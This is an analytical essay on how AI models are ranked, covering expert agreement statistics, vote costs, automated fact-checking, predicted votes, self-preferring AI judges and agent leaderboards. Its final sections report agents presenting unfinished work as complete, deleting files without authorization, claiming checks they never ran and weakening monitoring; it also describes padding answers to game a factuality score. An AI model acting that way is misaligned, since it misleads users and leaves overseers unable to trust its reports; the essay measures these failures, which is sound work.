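The simplest measure of agreement is how often two judges vote the same way on the same battle. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

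α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between judges of the same battle, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same votes were distributed among the battles at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, if judges choose A and B equally often and never declare a tie, they would disagree half the time by chance. If they disagree 20 percent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6.

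SciArena had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 battles. The two judges agreed 82 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. When judges saw their own battles again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues report that Ideation Arena's judges agreed on overall quality 56.8 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.61. These figures are hard to reconcile. The judges chose A in 44 percent of battles, B in 45 percent and a tie in 11 percent. If a tie counts as half agreement with either side, judges would agree 50.6 percent of the time by chance. An alpha of 0.61 would then require about 81 percent agreement, while 56.8 percent agreement would give an alpha of about 0.13. If only identical votes count as agreement, 56.8 percent agreement still gives an alpha below 0.3.

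The team may have calculated the two figures differently. The lower figure is probably the safer guide, because small pilot studies in biology and physics found similar agreement, at 54 and 56 percent.

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, again counting a tie as half agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report alpha because they considered such statistics less directly applicable to ordered grades like loss, tie and win, but alpha has a version for ordered grades that would have been useful here. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, presumably because they lost most of their comparisons, so graders could agree without judging the details the same way.

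The table compares agreement between experts with the best agreement between an AI judge and an expert. It also gives the estimated share of battles the judges could check.

| Project | Two experts | AI judge and expert | Implied checkable share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciArena | 82% | 65% | 64–80% |
| GDPval | 71% | 66% | 42–65% |
| Ideation Arena | 57% | 73% | 14–37% |

The estimates ignore ties and assume that judges choose correctly when they can check a battle and guess when they can't. The lower figure applies if both judges can check the same battles, and the higher one if one judge's ability to check a battle is unrelated to the other's. The true shares would be lower if the judges sometimes agreed because they both liked long or attractive answers.

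In the earlier example with two models, the more accurate one led only if voters could check at least 37.5 percent of battles. Judges can check more than that share in SciArena and GDPval, but probably less in Ideation Arena.

### How a stable ranking can come from judges who disagree

Judges can disagree often about individual battles and still produce a reliable ranking. Suppose each judge independently prefers system A to system B 60 percent of the time. Two judges of the same battle will agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely better than chance. But after 1,000 battles, A's share of the votes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so A is clearly ahead. With half the votes removed, the margin rises to only 4.3 points, and A is still clearly ahead.

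Ideation Arena's systems also have widely spread scores, from 675 to 1294, so the best system would beat the worst about 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues removed a random half of the judges 200 times and found that the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This test slightly overstates the ranking's stability, because the remaining judges also contributed to the full ranking. Comparing the two halves with each other would be stricter.

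The published scores also imply that two judges would agree about 60 percent of the time if they favored each system exactly as often as its score predicts but otherwise voted independently. They actually agreed 56.8 percent of the time. The judges therefore seem to agree on which systems are generally better but hardly at all on which particular proposals are. A laboratory could use this ranking to choose a system but shouldn't rely on one judge's vote to choose a proposal.

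SciArena has the opposite pattern. Its models are closer together, so their scores alone would produce only about 54 percent agreement, but Zhao and colleagues measured 82 percent. The researchers who vote mostly agree on which of two answers is better, but different models win on different questions, so SciArena still needs many votes to rank the models, even if every vote is good.

This difference also helps explain why AI judges do better in Ideation Arena than in SciArena. In Ideation Arena, always choosing the higher-ranked system would match about 72 percent of the experts' votes, and the best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched 73 percent. It could have reached that figure by recognizing which systems usually write better proposals. In SciArena, where choosing the higher-ranked model would help much less, the best AI judge, o3, matched only 65 percent of votes.

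A ranking can stay stable when judges are dropped and still be invalid. When Chen and colleagues corrected the Ideation Arena scores for length, the correlation with the original ranking on overall quality was only 0.84, so length affected the order more than dropping half the judges did. The correction may also have removed credit that longer proposals deserved, because many of the lowest-ranked proposals read like abstracts and left out the method. Finding out which ideas were good would require carrying out the research.

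### How many judges per battle

For a ranking, it is usually better to collect one vote on each of many battles than several votes on fewer battles. Additional judges repeat some of the information in the first vote, especially if they tend to agree. If two models are evenly matched and N votes are divided into battles with m judges each, those votes are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1) × (2a − 1))

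votes from separate battles, where a is how often two judges agree. Suppose an arena can afford 3,000 votes and assigns three judges to each of 1,000 battles. With SciArena's 82 percent agreement, the votes are worth about 1,300 separate ones. With Ideation Arena's 56.8 percent, they are worth about 2,400.

Several judges per battle are useful when the individual verdict matters, for example when a developer wants to train a model on it. An arena also needs more than one judge on some battles to measure agreement between judges.

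GDPval has only 220 tasks, so it uses each one repeatedly. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which produced 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders agreed 71 percent of the time, so for a model that matches the human professionals, these comparisons provide no more information than about 1,080 independent ones. The true number is probably lower, because a model that is bad at a task is likely to do badly in all three attempts.

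### What a vote costs

Patwardhan and colleagues paid contributors at least $40 an hour, and graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task. The researchers estimated the cost at $86 per review, based on median wages for each occupation, and noted that their experts' time was probably worth more. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model. The real cost may have been lower, because a grader who has already studied a task can judge the next attempt faster.

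The next table shows how the cost depends on the time spent, assuming the same hourly rate of about $47 and the 4,600 decisive votes needed to distinguish a 10-point lead from an even split.

| Time per vote | Cost per vote | Cost of 4,600 votes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $4 | $18,000 |
| 20 minutes | $16 | $73,000 |
| 109 minutes | $86 | $396,000 |

An arena with a fixed budget has to choose between more votes and more careful ones. Five minutes may be enough to check a citation or a short calculation, but not to review a contract. Specialists who are paid per vote also have an incentive to skim. GDPval's staff tracked how long the work took and flagged careless submissions, but a grader can spend an hour on a task and still miss an error.

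SciArena gives its users a literature search and two answers in return for their votes. In one study, four researchers used the site and several commercial tools for an hour each, and rated their likelihood of continuing to use SciArena between 7 and 9 out of 10. Collecting votes this way is much cheaper than hiring graders, but the arena can't control which questions people ask.

Even SciArena has too few votes to separate its best models. In January 2026, o3 led with 1151 points from 1,076 battles, and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1126 from 341. The margin of error on that 25-point gap is about 42 points. Each model would need around 1,500 battles against evenly matched opponents to distinguish the two. New models have the fewest votes, so a specialist arena's scores are least precise for the models its readers are probably most curious about.

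Specialists can also write grading instructions once for use with many models. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 finance and legal professionals supplied questions and a list of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each. An AI judge checks every answer against the list, so testing another model takes no more of the professionals' time. The AI judge agreed with experts 80.2 percent of the time, about as often as two experts agreed (79.6 percent). However, answers can gain or lose points only for things the professionals thought to include.

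### Specialist votes in medicine

SciArena's healthcare category shows that specialist votes in medicine are promising but hard to collect in sufficient numbers. Its original panel had 16 healthcare researchers in fields including clinical medicine, pharmacy, public health and neuroscience. Their agreement was 87 percent, the highest of SciArena's four disciplines, compared with 78 percent in the humanities and social sciences.

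These researchers were graduate students judging summaries of medical literature. Their votes are relevant to someone preparing a literature review, but don't show which model gives patients the safest advice. For example, a practicing doctor might notice that a well-cited treatment is unsuitable for an elderly patient with kidney disease, while a laboratory researcher might not.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in healthcare with 1162 points, ahead of o3 with 1154. But Gemini had only 215 battles across all four disciplines. If a quarter of them were about healthcare, the margin of error on its healthcare score would exceed 90 points, so the votes don't establish which model is best in medicine.

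Ideation Arena's biology pilot was even smaller, with four experts who judged about 50 comparisons each. GPT-5.1 came first with 1238 points, and an agent called AI-Researcher came second with 1166, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. The pilot clearly separated GPT-5.1 from GPT-4o, which was almost 500 points behind, so a small panel can rule out a weak model even though it can't choose between strong ones.

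### When the model does better than the specialist

In GDPval's first results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human professional's 47.6 percent of the time. By April 2026, the figures were 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

These scores count ties as wins for the model, so if 10 percent of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55 percent rather than 50. The leading models now score well above that on these tasks.

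A grader can recognize that a model's answer is better than a colleague's and still be unable to find all of the model's errors. As models improve, their remaining errors are likely to be ones that professionals would also make or overlook. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest comparing models' work with a stronger model's instead of a human's, so that scores can keep rising. This would raise the standard models have to beat, but it wouldn't make the graders more knowledgeable.

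Blinding may also become less effective as graders learn to recognize models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the writing unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with an opinion of one of these models could have guessed which files it had written.

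Win rates also don't show how serious the failures are, because a dangerous diagnosis and a slightly dull report each count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human. The reviewers rated about 3 percent of its failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23 percent of cases the reviewers thought the model's work was better than the human's.

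Harder tasks can separate the models again. In November 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test in which models have to find the relevant information in a large simulated workplace. The best model completed only 12 percent of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. So models that usually match professionals when given clear instructions can still fail when they have to work out what matters.

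### Answers an expert can check but could not have written

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task but 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. The difference can be even greater for a mathematical proof, because a mathematician who might never have found the argument can still check that each step follows from the one before.

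Specialists will probably remain useful judges of work that can be checked in parts. An accountant can trace a total back to the invoices, a historian can compare a quotation with its source, and a programmer can run code on difficult cases.

Judges have a much harder time noticing what an answer leaves out. A literature review can describe 20 papers correctly and omit the one that contradicts them, and a clear, consistent contract can fail to mention a major risk. Unless the other answer includes the missing item, a judge has to know the subject well enough to think of it.

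Some answers can't be fully checked when the judge votes. Nobody knows whether a research idea works until someone tries it, or whether a forecast is right until the date arrives. Of Ideation Arena's five criteria, judges agreed least on feasibility, at 53.8 percent. An arena could compare the original votes with the results for a sample of research ideas, once researchers had carried out both projects in each battle.

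## Checking answers by machine and adding the result to the ranking

Someone who can't judge a whole answer can often check single statements in it by looking them up. Voters rarely do, because looking up ten statements takes much longer than voting, but software can look up millions. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking for its text and web search leaderboards that combines votes with these automated checks. The default ranking still omits the checks, and readers have to turn on the new one in the leaderboard's filters.

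### Scoring the facts in one battle

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. It would keep a statement of the US president's age, but not an opinion of his performance or a detail about a character the model invented for a story. Technical claims, such as the default setting of a function in a programming library, also qualify.

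AI agents then search the web for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. A claim counts as true, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), if it agrees with verifiable information from credible online sources. Arena calibrates the raw estimates, adjusting them by comparison with claims whose labels have been verified. If calibration works, about 80 percent of the claims that receive a probability of 0.8 are true.

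Arena averages the probabilities in each answer and turns the difference between the two averages into a result between 0 and 1:

A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m_A − m_B)/T))

Here m_A and m_B are the two averages, and T is a constant that sets how much a difference between them counts. Suppose answer A makes five claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.80. Answer B makes three, with an average of 0.90. If T were 0.05, A's result would be 0.12 and B's 0.88, so A would lose most of the credit for the battle because of one doubtful claim.

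Arena chooses T so that factuality results vary as much as votes do. Because most votes are outright wins or losses, the curve has to be steep, so a modest difference in average truth counts as nearly a full win.

Some answers make no claims that the web can settle, so Arena needs rules for them.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | Between 0 and 1, from the formula |
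| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the claims |
| Neither | None, and the battle counts only as a vote |

An answer without checkable claims therefore never loses on factuality, and it ties even with an answer that makes ten correct claims. Arena relies on the votes to penalize evasive answers, reasonably assuming that people dislike them.

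### Combining the facts with the votes

Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality results together. It looks for the scores that minimize

loss = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty on extreme scores

L_votes measures how badly the scores predict the votes, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and L_facts does the same for the factuality results. The factuality weight, w, is the share of the combined score that comes from checked claims, 25 percent by default.

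Suppose a model wins 46 percent of votes against a rival but has an average factuality result of 0.69. If each loss is an average over its own battles and the penalty is negligible, the best-fitting win rate is the weighted average of the two figures. At the default weight, that is 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.69, or 51.75 percent.

| Factuality weight | Combined win rate | Lead in Arena score |
|---:|---:|---:|
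| 0% | 46.0% | −28 |
| 10% | 48.3% | −12 |
| 25% | 51.8% | +12 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +53 |
| 100% | 69.0% | +139 |

The model overtakes its rival once the weight passes about 17 percent, so their order depends on Arena's choice of 25 percent. No calculation shows that 25 percent is right. The company says it is high enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring well but low enough to respect people's preferences. Readers can't change the weight on the leaderboard, but the launch post plots how each model's score varies with it.

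At the default weight, one percentage point of votes counts as much as three points of factuality. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline the hardest questions, which raises its average factuality result by 3 points but lowers its share of votes by 3 points. The model's combined win rate falls by 1.5 points. It would rise only if the model lost less than 1 point of votes.

Arena also says that unfactual models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight. That is about right for a very inaccurate model. A model with an average result of 0.35 against an equally ranked rival would need 55 percent of the votes to stay level. That is equivalent to a lead of 35 rating points, and the top ten text models were only 26 points apart in late November. But a model with an average result of 0.45 would need a lead of 12 points, which a popular model could well have.

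Adding factuality makes the scores less precise, because Arena has checked far fewer battles than people have voted on. At launch it had checked about 130,000 text battles, of which roughly 99,000 contained a checkable claim. If those 99,000 battles were spread evenly across 100 models, each model would appear in about 2,000 of them, and a score based on facts alone would have a margin of error of around 15 points. At the default weight, a model with a 3-point margin from votes alone would have a combined margin of about 5 points. Arena notes that the margins tend to widen as factuality gets more weight.

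### Which models gain and which lose

Arena checked more than 2 million claims for the launch, over 1.3 million from text battles and over 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. It rated 87 percent of the text claims and 89 percent of the search claims true.

These rates are for single claims, and text answers averaged five claims each. If errors fell at random, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87⁵). Search answers averaged nearly ten claims, and the same calculation for ten gives 69 percent, even though each claim in them is slightly more likely to be true. Errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the real shares would be lower.

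The next table summarizes Arena's findings for the main developers. Arena made all the measurements itself, and some of the developers are its customers.

| Developer | Scores as factuality counts for more | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rise or stay level | Steady improvement |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Rise or stay level | Much worse with Grok 4.1, better since |
| Anthropic | Fall or stay level | About level for a year |
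| Google | Fall or stay level | About level, with Gemini 2.5 still its most factual series |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement on the first Muse Spark |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.1 falls heavily | – |

Most open-source models and most of the models that voters liked best also lost points. Human preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in factuality. So Arena scores have often risen without a drop in false statements.

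Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 20 points below Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the text ranking, although Arena's comparison implies that it was the most factual Opus model at the time. Voters may have missed that improvement or disliked something else about the model. The factuality checks support the expert ranking of Grok 4.1, which was almost level with Claude Opus 4.5 on general prompts but far behind on expert ones. In those checks, the Grok 4.1 series made many more errors than Grok 4.

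Claims were most often true in answers to mathematics questions and least often true in answers to legal and government questions. If Arena's visitors are like Scale's, few of the people who ask about law are lawyers, so few voters could have caught the errors in legal answers.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and described the two as largely independent. This is the most direct evidence so far that a high rank in the ordinary text leaderboard is only weak evidence of factual accuracy. However, noisy measurements weaken the observed correlation. If random error made up half the variation in factuality scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. Models may also differ too little in accuracy for voters to notice, even if voters notice many individual errors.

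Arena could settle this more directly with the audited battles, because each has both a vote and a factuality result. It could take the battles where one answer was clearly more factual and count how often voters chose that answer. A rate near 50 percent would mean voters were missing the errors or didn't mind them, and the rate for each subject would show where votes can be trusted.

### What the checks leave out

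A web search can't settle whether an answer's reasoning and judgment are sound. A legal answer can quote three statutes correctly and then apply the wrong one. A medical answer can describe a treatment accurately but recommend it to a patient who shouldn't have it. Every claim in such an answer may pass the check even though the advice is wrong, and important omissions don't affect the average.

The method also excludes statements about the model's own actions. Arena's example is a claim that all the tests ran and passed, when the model had run none. The company calls this a hallucination but not a factuality error.

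Because the score is an average, a model can raise it by adding obvious truths. In the earlier example, answer A had an average of 0.80 and lost with a result of 0.12. If A adds five obvious claims, each with a probability of 0.99, its average rises to 0.895 and the battle is nearly a tie, at 0.47. With ten such claims, A wins with 0.63, although it still contains the doubtful claim. Padding might also win votes, since voters tend to prefer longer answers. Arena could limit this by discarding claims that nearly every model gets right, or by counting false claims as well as averaging.

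The average also ignores how much an error matters. The wrong year for a drug's approval and the wrong dose of the drug each count as one false claim. Arena concedes that the checking is "very pedantic", more so than an ordinary person would be. It says its main reason for not ranking on facts alone is that a long, helpful answer that is 90 percent true would lose to a nearly empty one that is entirely true, even though most people would prefer the long one unless the stakes were extremely high.

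### Whether machines check facts better than people

Arena says one reason it launched the ranking is that models are increasingly better than humans at checking facts, but it doesn't report a test of this claim. Older experiments offer some indirect support. The crowd workers whom Hosking and colleagues paid to look for factual errors found far fewer than the researchers did, and few voters in the search arena seem to have opened the cited links. Software that opens every link could therefore check citations better than most of those voters, even if it isn't very accurate.

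A fairer comparison would be with a specialist who has enough time and the same search tools. Both would rate the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third party would investigate each disagreement. The claims should include recent events and disputed points of law, because almost any checker does well on easily verified facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower.

Calibration doesn't answer the question. If 87 percent of claims are true, a system that gives every claim a probability of 0.87 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell true claims from false ones. A system can also be calibrated overall but give legal claims probabilities that are too high and medical claims probabilities that are too low, which would favor models that receive more legal questions. Calibration also fits the system to a set of labels, so any errors in those labels carry over into the scores.

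The checkers are also language models, and may make the same factual mistakes as the models they check. Suppose two models each get 13 percent of their claims wrong, but the checkers miss a fifth of one model's errors. That model would appear to get only 10.4 percent wrong. Web searches reduce this problem because the evidence comes from outside the checker, but the checker can still miss an error if the same mistake is common on the web or if it misreads the page it finds.

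Despite these weaknesses, the factuality scores are at least as good a guide to accuracy as votes, because the checkers look for evidence, unlike a voter who is guessing. But Arena's figures would be more convincing if outsiders had repeated the checks on a sample of claims.

### Predicting votes instead of collecting them

Machines can also replace the vote. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number, on millions of past votes. The program learned to give higher numbers to the answers people had preferred.

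To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts from recent battles, along with one of the answers that people saw for each. The new model answers the same prompts, and a reward model scores both answers. Arena converts the difference in scores into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer, and counts that probability as a fractional vote. It then fits the ranking as usual, using these predicted votes for the new model and human votes for the others. This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive.

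Arena tested AutoEval fairly, by training it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and then scoring models released later. Its ranking correlated with the live-vote ranking at above 0.98. As with the arena's agreement with other tests, a high correlation is easy to reach when the models differ widely, so the results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the higher-scoring model more than 90 percent of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. It can therefore place a new model roughly, but it can't reliably order models a few points apart, such as the six Anthropic models that human votes couldn't separate in November either.

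AutoEval predicts what people would choose, so it repeats their mistakes. If voters tend to prefer confident errors, an accurate reward model will score those errors higher too. Arena reports that its reward model predicts text votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This makes it a better substitute for voters, but it would be a worse measure of correctness if the other models disagreed with voters because those models had detected errors.

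A good predictor of votes can also help train models to win them. In October 2026, Arena (2026) reported that it had trained image generators with a mixture of written criteria and preference signals learned from 5 million votes. One of them, an open model called FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live leaderboard. Pleasing people is much of the purpose of an image, but with text the same approach would reward a model for anything voters like, whether or not it is true.

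Predicted votes could also be wrong in ways that real votes are not, for example if people tired of a style that the reward model had learned to favor. *AutoEval Done Right*, a statistical paper on a similar idea, describes how a small number of human labels can correct a large number of machine ones. Suppose a program judges 20,000 battles and finds that a new model wins 55 percent. People have also voted on 1,000 of those battles, and in that sample the model wins 55 percent according to the program but 52 percent according to people. Subtracting the 3-point difference lowers the estimate for all 20,000 battles to 52 percent.

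The correction saves votes only if the program and the people usually agree. If they disagree in 10 percent of battles, the 1,000 votes combined with the program's results give a more precise estimate than 2,000 votes alone. If they disagree in 30 percent, this simple correction is less precise than using the votes alone. Either way, it adjusts the program's results toward what people prefer, so it can't fix people's mistakes.

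### AI judges and their own answers

An alternative is to ask an ordinary language model, with no special training as a judge, which answer is better. Developers and researchers do this constantly because it is cheap and needs no votes. A leaderboard that used such judges would have a conflict of interest, since the judges are often among the models it ranks.

In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers "70% more often" than people did. If this means 1.7 times the rate, a model whose answers people chose half the time would choose its own 85 percent of the time. Those choices would give it a lead of about 300 points over a model that people rated as its equal.

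The comparison with people matters because a model's preference for its own answers can be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that stronger models often show more self-preference, and that their answers may be better. They add that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where nobody could tell bias from quality. Comparing a judge with voters adjusts for the quality that voters can see, but not for errors that the judge detected and the voters missed.

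A judge can also choose its own wrong answer because of a factual error. If a model has wrongly learned that a contract needs two witnesses instead of one, it will probably give that answer and approve the same answer from any other source. This is a reason to distrust the judge on that question, but it isn't favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, warn that studies often mix self-preference with other causes, and estimate that correcting one such confusion could reduce measurement error by 89.6 percent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, address the same problem by measuring self-preference against trusted judgments of the answers.

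Barring models from judging battles in which they took part would stop them from directly favoring their own answers, but it would not make their rankings match people's. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare answers from 22 models to 750 prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. Such tests usually save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. The researchers tried all 22 models as the anchor and compared each resulting ranking with Arena's text leaderboard.

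They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48, which means the AI judge and the voters agreed on the order of 74 percent of the 231 pairs and disagreed on 26 percent, or about 60. The worst anchor was o3, with a tau of 0.32. It was the strongest model and beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those results could not show how the others compared. Models from the middle of the ranking generally made better anchors.

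The choice of anchor explains only a small part of the disagreement with voters. Rankings based on a single anchor had an average tau of 0.90 with a ranking in which the same judge compared every pair of models, so they ordered about 5 percent of pairs differently. Even that full ranking must therefore have ordered at least 21 percent of pairs differently from the voters.

The judge and the voters also worked from different prompts. The 750 prompts were mostly difficult questions in programming, mathematics and logic, while Arena's text ranking covers everything its visitors ask. AutoEval's much higher agreement is not surprising, because it uses prompts from recent battles and was trained on votes. Without an answer key, a tau of 0.48 can't show whether the judge or the crowd was closer to the truth, but it does show that readers can't assume a ranking by AI judges will match a ranking by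 people.

### Giving voters the results before they vote

An arena could show fact-checks to voters instead of adding them to the score afterward. In February, Arena (2026) was already testing a tool that could do this, a button labeled "Verify Claims". After a chatbot answers, several other models check each factual claim. The site highlights where the models agree or disagree and shows a percentage for how likely each claim is to be accurate. Users can click a claim to read each model's reasoning.

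At that time, the button worked only in direct text chats, where people talk to one model they have chosen, so it didn't help anyone vote in ordinary battles, where it could make a large difference. In the earlier example of an accurate model and a more pleasing one, raising the checkable share from 20 to 50 percent would turn the accurate model's 19-point deficit into a 14-point lead.

This approach lets the person who asked the question decide how much an error matters. A voter could forgive a wrong publication date but reject a wrong dose, a distinction the factuality score can't make. But many voters would probably accept the percentages without reading the reasoning, so an error in the checks would affect their votes. Several models may also agree because they learned the same mistake.

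Arena could measure both effects by showing the checks to a random half of voters. The difference between the two groups' rankings would show how much the missing information mattered. Including a few claims with known answers would show how often voters followed a wrong check.

### Scoring what agents do

Arena's newest rankings use records of what happened in each session instead of votes. They cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing files and searching the web. A person can't easily compare two long agent sessions side by side. Arena launched these rankings, called Agent Arena, on 4 June 2026. In one week that year, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks, and three quarters of sessions used at least one tool.

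Arena assigns the model at random, so that each one receives a similar mixture of users and tasks. It can then estimate a model's effect on any recorded outcome:

effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome with a model chosen at random

If users approve 70 percent of tasks done by one model and 62 percent across all models, its effect is 8 percentage points. Arena gives more weight to sessions with rarely assigned models, to balance the comparison, and to recent sessions. It calculated the effect on five outcomes and averaged the results:

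- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 13 August, with a net improvement of 12.19 percent, based on nearly 1.8 million sessions.

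The session's log records failed commands and calls to nonexistent tools, whatever the user thinks. The other three outcomes depend on the user, who usually sees more than a voter does. Someone who has asked for a spreadsheet can open it and try the formulas. But users can still approve work that contains an error they haven't found. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. One reports all 30 of its failures, while the other makes 15 of its failures look like finished work. If users approve everything that looks finished, the first agent scores 70 percent and the second 85.

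Arena has seen agents leave part of a task undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". It describes bluffing as rarer than openly incomplete work but more consequential.

Even outcomes taken from logs are difficult to define. Arena changed two of its measures in the autumn of 2026 because they gave agents no credit for avoiding mistakes. One measured how well agents responded to correction, but counted only turns after a user's correction. The other measured recovery from failed commands, and its simple rules also mistook some successful commands for failures. Since 12 October, an AI judge has decided which commands failed, and many models' scores have shifted. A ranking based on logs can therefore depend on AI judges too, although deciding whether a command failed is easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

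Arena revised the method again on 18 November and now publishes separate indexes for different kinds of work. In the coding index of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points. On task completion alone, Arena put the gap between them at 4 points, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead of both. Most of the lead must therefore come from other parts of the index, which include praise, response to correction and reliable use of commands. Fable 5.2 was also slower and more expensive. Its median task took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 for Opus 5.5.

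### Failures that satisfied users miss

Arena launched the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to record failures that approval can hide: unauthorized actions, false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (falsely claiming to have finished a task). Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, but that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never performed. UA.News reported that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

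Anthropic's models therefore did worse here than in the coding index. The lists are six weeks apart and may cover different model versions, but the contrast is a reason to read them separately. An agent can please its users and finish their work while doing things they didn't authorize and haven't noticed.

The ranking is probably much less precise than the number of sessions suggests, because serious failures are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study posted on LessWrong, found severe overselling, which is similar to deceptive completion, in 1.8 percent of the real coding sessions it examined. In 1.9 percent, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. If Arena's sessions were spread evenly across models, each model would have about 3,300. A model with a 1.8 percent failure rate would then fail in about 60 sessions, and the margin of error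 on that rate would be roughly half a percentage point either way. Arena couldn't reliably distinguish it from a model that failed in 2.3 percent of sessions.

The LessWrong study couldn't compare models, because each had worked on a different, nonrandom set of tasks. Agent Arena's random assignment solves that problem if the Alignment Index uses it too. Neither approach can count deceptions that leave no trace in the record.

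A session log is better evidence than any voter's judgment for some claims that a web search can't settle. If an agent says that it ran the tests and they passed, the log shows whether it ran them and whether they passed. It can't show whether they were the right tests, and when the agent's work is a legal opinion or a diagnosis, the log may contain nothing to check it against.
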